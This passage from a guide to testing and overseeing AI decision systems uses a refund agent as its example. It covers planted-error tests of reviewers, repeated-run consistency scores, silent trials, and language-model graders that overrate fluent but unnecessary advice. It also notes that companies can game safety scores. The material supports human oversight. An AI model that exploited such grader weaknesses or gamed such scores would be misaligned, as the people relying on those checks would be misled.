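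If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. They may therefore be missing about 22% to 40% of errors, so the estimated harm from that decision varies by a factor of nearly two. Dividing the 100 errors evenly among five kinds makes the ranges much wider. If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 errors of one kind, the range for that kind is about 48% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the team would need about 290 planted errors before the change and another 290 after it.

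A realistic test with 100 planted errors takes time. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a queue in which every third case is wrong will overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. If planted errors make up 1% of the queue, reviewers must go through 10,000 cases.

The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. Old mistakes from the company's records are a good source, although somebody eventually noticed those, and the ones nobody noticed were probably harder to spot. The team should also count the correct recommendations that reviewers overturn during the test, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

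Rules and models that act as checks need the same test, with errors their developers haven't seen. Zheng and colleagues' healthcare controller, for example, failed when its phrases were reworded.

### Repeating identical cases

If a system approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday, at least one of the answers is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency in 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is

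(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The tasks came from a test of general assistants and a simulation of airline customer service. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Most models coped well with the failed tools, but many did worse with the reworded instructions. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose much more.

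Only 26 of the airline tasks were usable, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The researchers also ran each benchmark with just one kind of agent software, and a language model judged the safety violations.

A high score doesn't mean the answers are right, because a task that fails all five runs also scores 1. The test is useful for finding tasks whose outcome depends on luck, though five runs may be too few. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time. A team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

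### Running the system without effect

New cases may differ from old ones. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, warns that tests on stored data can substantially overestimate how reliable a system will be in a clinic, where staff are short of time and information is often incomplete. A team can test the system on new cases with a *silent trial*, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. The system records what it would have done in each case. Penda Health ran AI Consult this way for clinicians who didn't have access to it.

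According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial can show how accurate the system is on incoming cases, how long it takes, whether the data fits, and how it fails. It can't show whether people would make better decisions with the system or spend less time on each case, because nobody sees the output.

Silent trials also suit single decisions better than long tasks, because an agent's actions change what happens next. If the refund agent drafts a message asking for a photograph of the damage, but the customer receives the clerk's message instead, the agent never gets the photograph, and the rest of its run bears little resemblance to what would have happened live.

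*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, places the silent trial third of six stages. The first two test the model on past data, including data from other places and periods. After the silent trial, clinicians use the system in a small study that checks for automation bias and records how often they overrule it. A randomised trial then compares the system with ordinary prescribing, and monitoring continues after launch. The developers must lock the model before the silent trial so that the results apply to the version used with patients.

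Few teams outside medicine will go through all six stages, but a shop could randomly assign 5% of its requests to the new design, with a low limit on payments, and compare them with the rest. Teams have no standard procedure to copy, so they have to decide for themselves how many cases to run and which results would stop the launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI, found that the methods of silent trials vary widely and cites another review that found no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

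### When a model does the grading

All of these tests produce more answers than people can easily mark, so teams often have a language model mark them. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can find the faulty steps in an agent's work. The dataset contains 1,000 runs by agents that used tools, with 8,509 steps in total. Two people labeled each step as correct, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

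The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning switched on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. But it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. The two models examined in detail both tended to mark steps as correct too often, so a team that relied on such a grader would probably underestimate its own system's error rate. Newer models may do better, which a team can check by having people label a few hundred steps from its own system and comparing their labels with the model's.

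The benchmark also shows why a team should grade the steps as well as the outcome, since between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the kind of task. The share of correct steps can also mislead. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models that produced the runs, yet had a relatively high share of correct steps because it often gave up on difficult tasks before making more mistakes.

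Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, describes a case in which the grading model may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. He tested several systems on the records of 800 Open University students at four points in a course. Each system could recommend a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload, or no action. He took the correct answers from a coded reference rule that used each student's final result. On day 56, the rule recommended no action for 70.1% of students, but GPT-4o, working from a structured summary of each student's record, recommended action for 73%. By the rule's standard, GPT-4o recommended action for more than 60% of the students who needed none.

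A language model then scored the advice. In the main results, it gave this version of GPT-4o 0.899 out of 1, higher than it scored two other versions that recommended less unnecessary action that day. Atkinson's explanation is that a confident, detailed argument for calling a student reads well whether or not the student needs the call.

The study has serious weaknesses. Atkinson heads the company that develops the rival system he recommends, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. He wrote the reference rule, so nobody knows whether the extra contact would have helped the students. His system matched the rule closely, but he had trained it on the rule's answers.

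Some of the figures also contradict each other. In the main table, GPT-4o matches the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56, but if it recommended action for 73% of them, the highest possible match would be about 57%. Another passage gives 51.9%. The judge's score for the same version also appears as 0.710, which would put it second of the three. A grader could plausibly reward fluent, unnecessary advice, but this study is weak evidence of how often that happens.

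A better prompt also removed much of the problem. Atkinson rewrote the instructions for one of the other versions, added examples of students who needed no action, and reduced the randomness of its answers. On day 56, the original version had recommended action for 28 percentage points more students than the rule did, while the revised version recommended it for about six points fewer than the rule. Its match with the rule rose from 67.2% to 87.8%. Atkinson stresses that the new prompt overcorrected and made the system miss students who needed help. Those misses might do more harm than unnecessary calls, but the match rate counts both errors equally. A system that never recommended action would still match the rule 70.1% of the time on day 56.

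### Signs that the design is failing

A design that passes every test can still stop working after launch. One possible sign is that reviewers approve nearly everything, but they may do so because the system makes few errors or because they have approval fatigue. Deliberately planting errors in the cases they review shows which explanation is right. If reviewers approve 99% of ordinary cases and 95% of planted errors, they aren't checking carefully.

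Workarounds are another sign. If refunds above £200 need a clerk's approval, an employee in a hurry may split a £390 refund into two payments of £195. The error log will look normal, but a chart of payment amounts will show a cluster just below £200. Staff may also reword a request until the system accepts it, which leaves a series of nearly identical requests.

Decisions can also return to the model through edits to its prompt. Suppose the shop has moved its refund policy into code, and the model now only describes the damage to each item. Somebody then adds a line telling the model to "give loyal customers the benefit of the doubt". The model may now describe the damage differently depending on the customer, and so influence who gets a refund, although the code hasn't changed. To prevent this, the team should treat every change to a prompt as a change to the program, updating the decision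 inventory and replaying the same test cases before the new prompt goes live.

Regular sampling can catch a slower decline. If a system normally gets 1% of its decisions wrong and staff check 200 random cases a week, they should find about two errors. Six or more would turn up by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, or about once a year, so any week with that many is worth investigating.

### When to give a decision back

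Some checks stop being worth keeping as models improve. The evidence for removing a check should be about the specific decision it covers, since a higher score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a model reads the shop's refund policy correctly.

The break-even rule for reviews gives an error rate to test against. In the earlier example of £500 payments, a clerk's review that costs £1 and catches 90% of the wrong ones pays for itself as long as the model is wrong more than once in 450 payments. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below that, the shop needs about 1,350 payments with no mistakes, or about 2,100 with one mistake. The shop has to restart the count if the model changes.

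The fewer mistakes the clerk catches, the easier this target is to meet. At a catch rate of only 10%, the review stops paying for itself once the model's error rate falls below 2%, which 150 payments without a mistake would be enough to show. But a model that is wrong 2% of the time costs the shop an average of £10 per payment, with or without this clerk. The shop should replace such a weak check with a better one before it considers letting the model act alone.

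Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own. They also warn that companies can game such scores, and that a good score is not enough evidence to justify deploying an agent.

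A cautious shop would give the decision back to the AI system in stages, starting with refunds under £20, where a mistake costs little. The payment limits would stay in code, and the shop would keep checking a random sample of refunds.

Taking a decision away from the model again should require less evidence than giving it back. An unnecessary review costs the shop £1, while waiting for statistical certainty could mean paying out hundreds of wrong refunds. A shop could make the change automatic by sending all payments to a clerk once the weekly sample contains six errors. Someone has to be responsible for that rule and have the power to apply it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that call for clear ownership and a plan for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor or withdraw their models.
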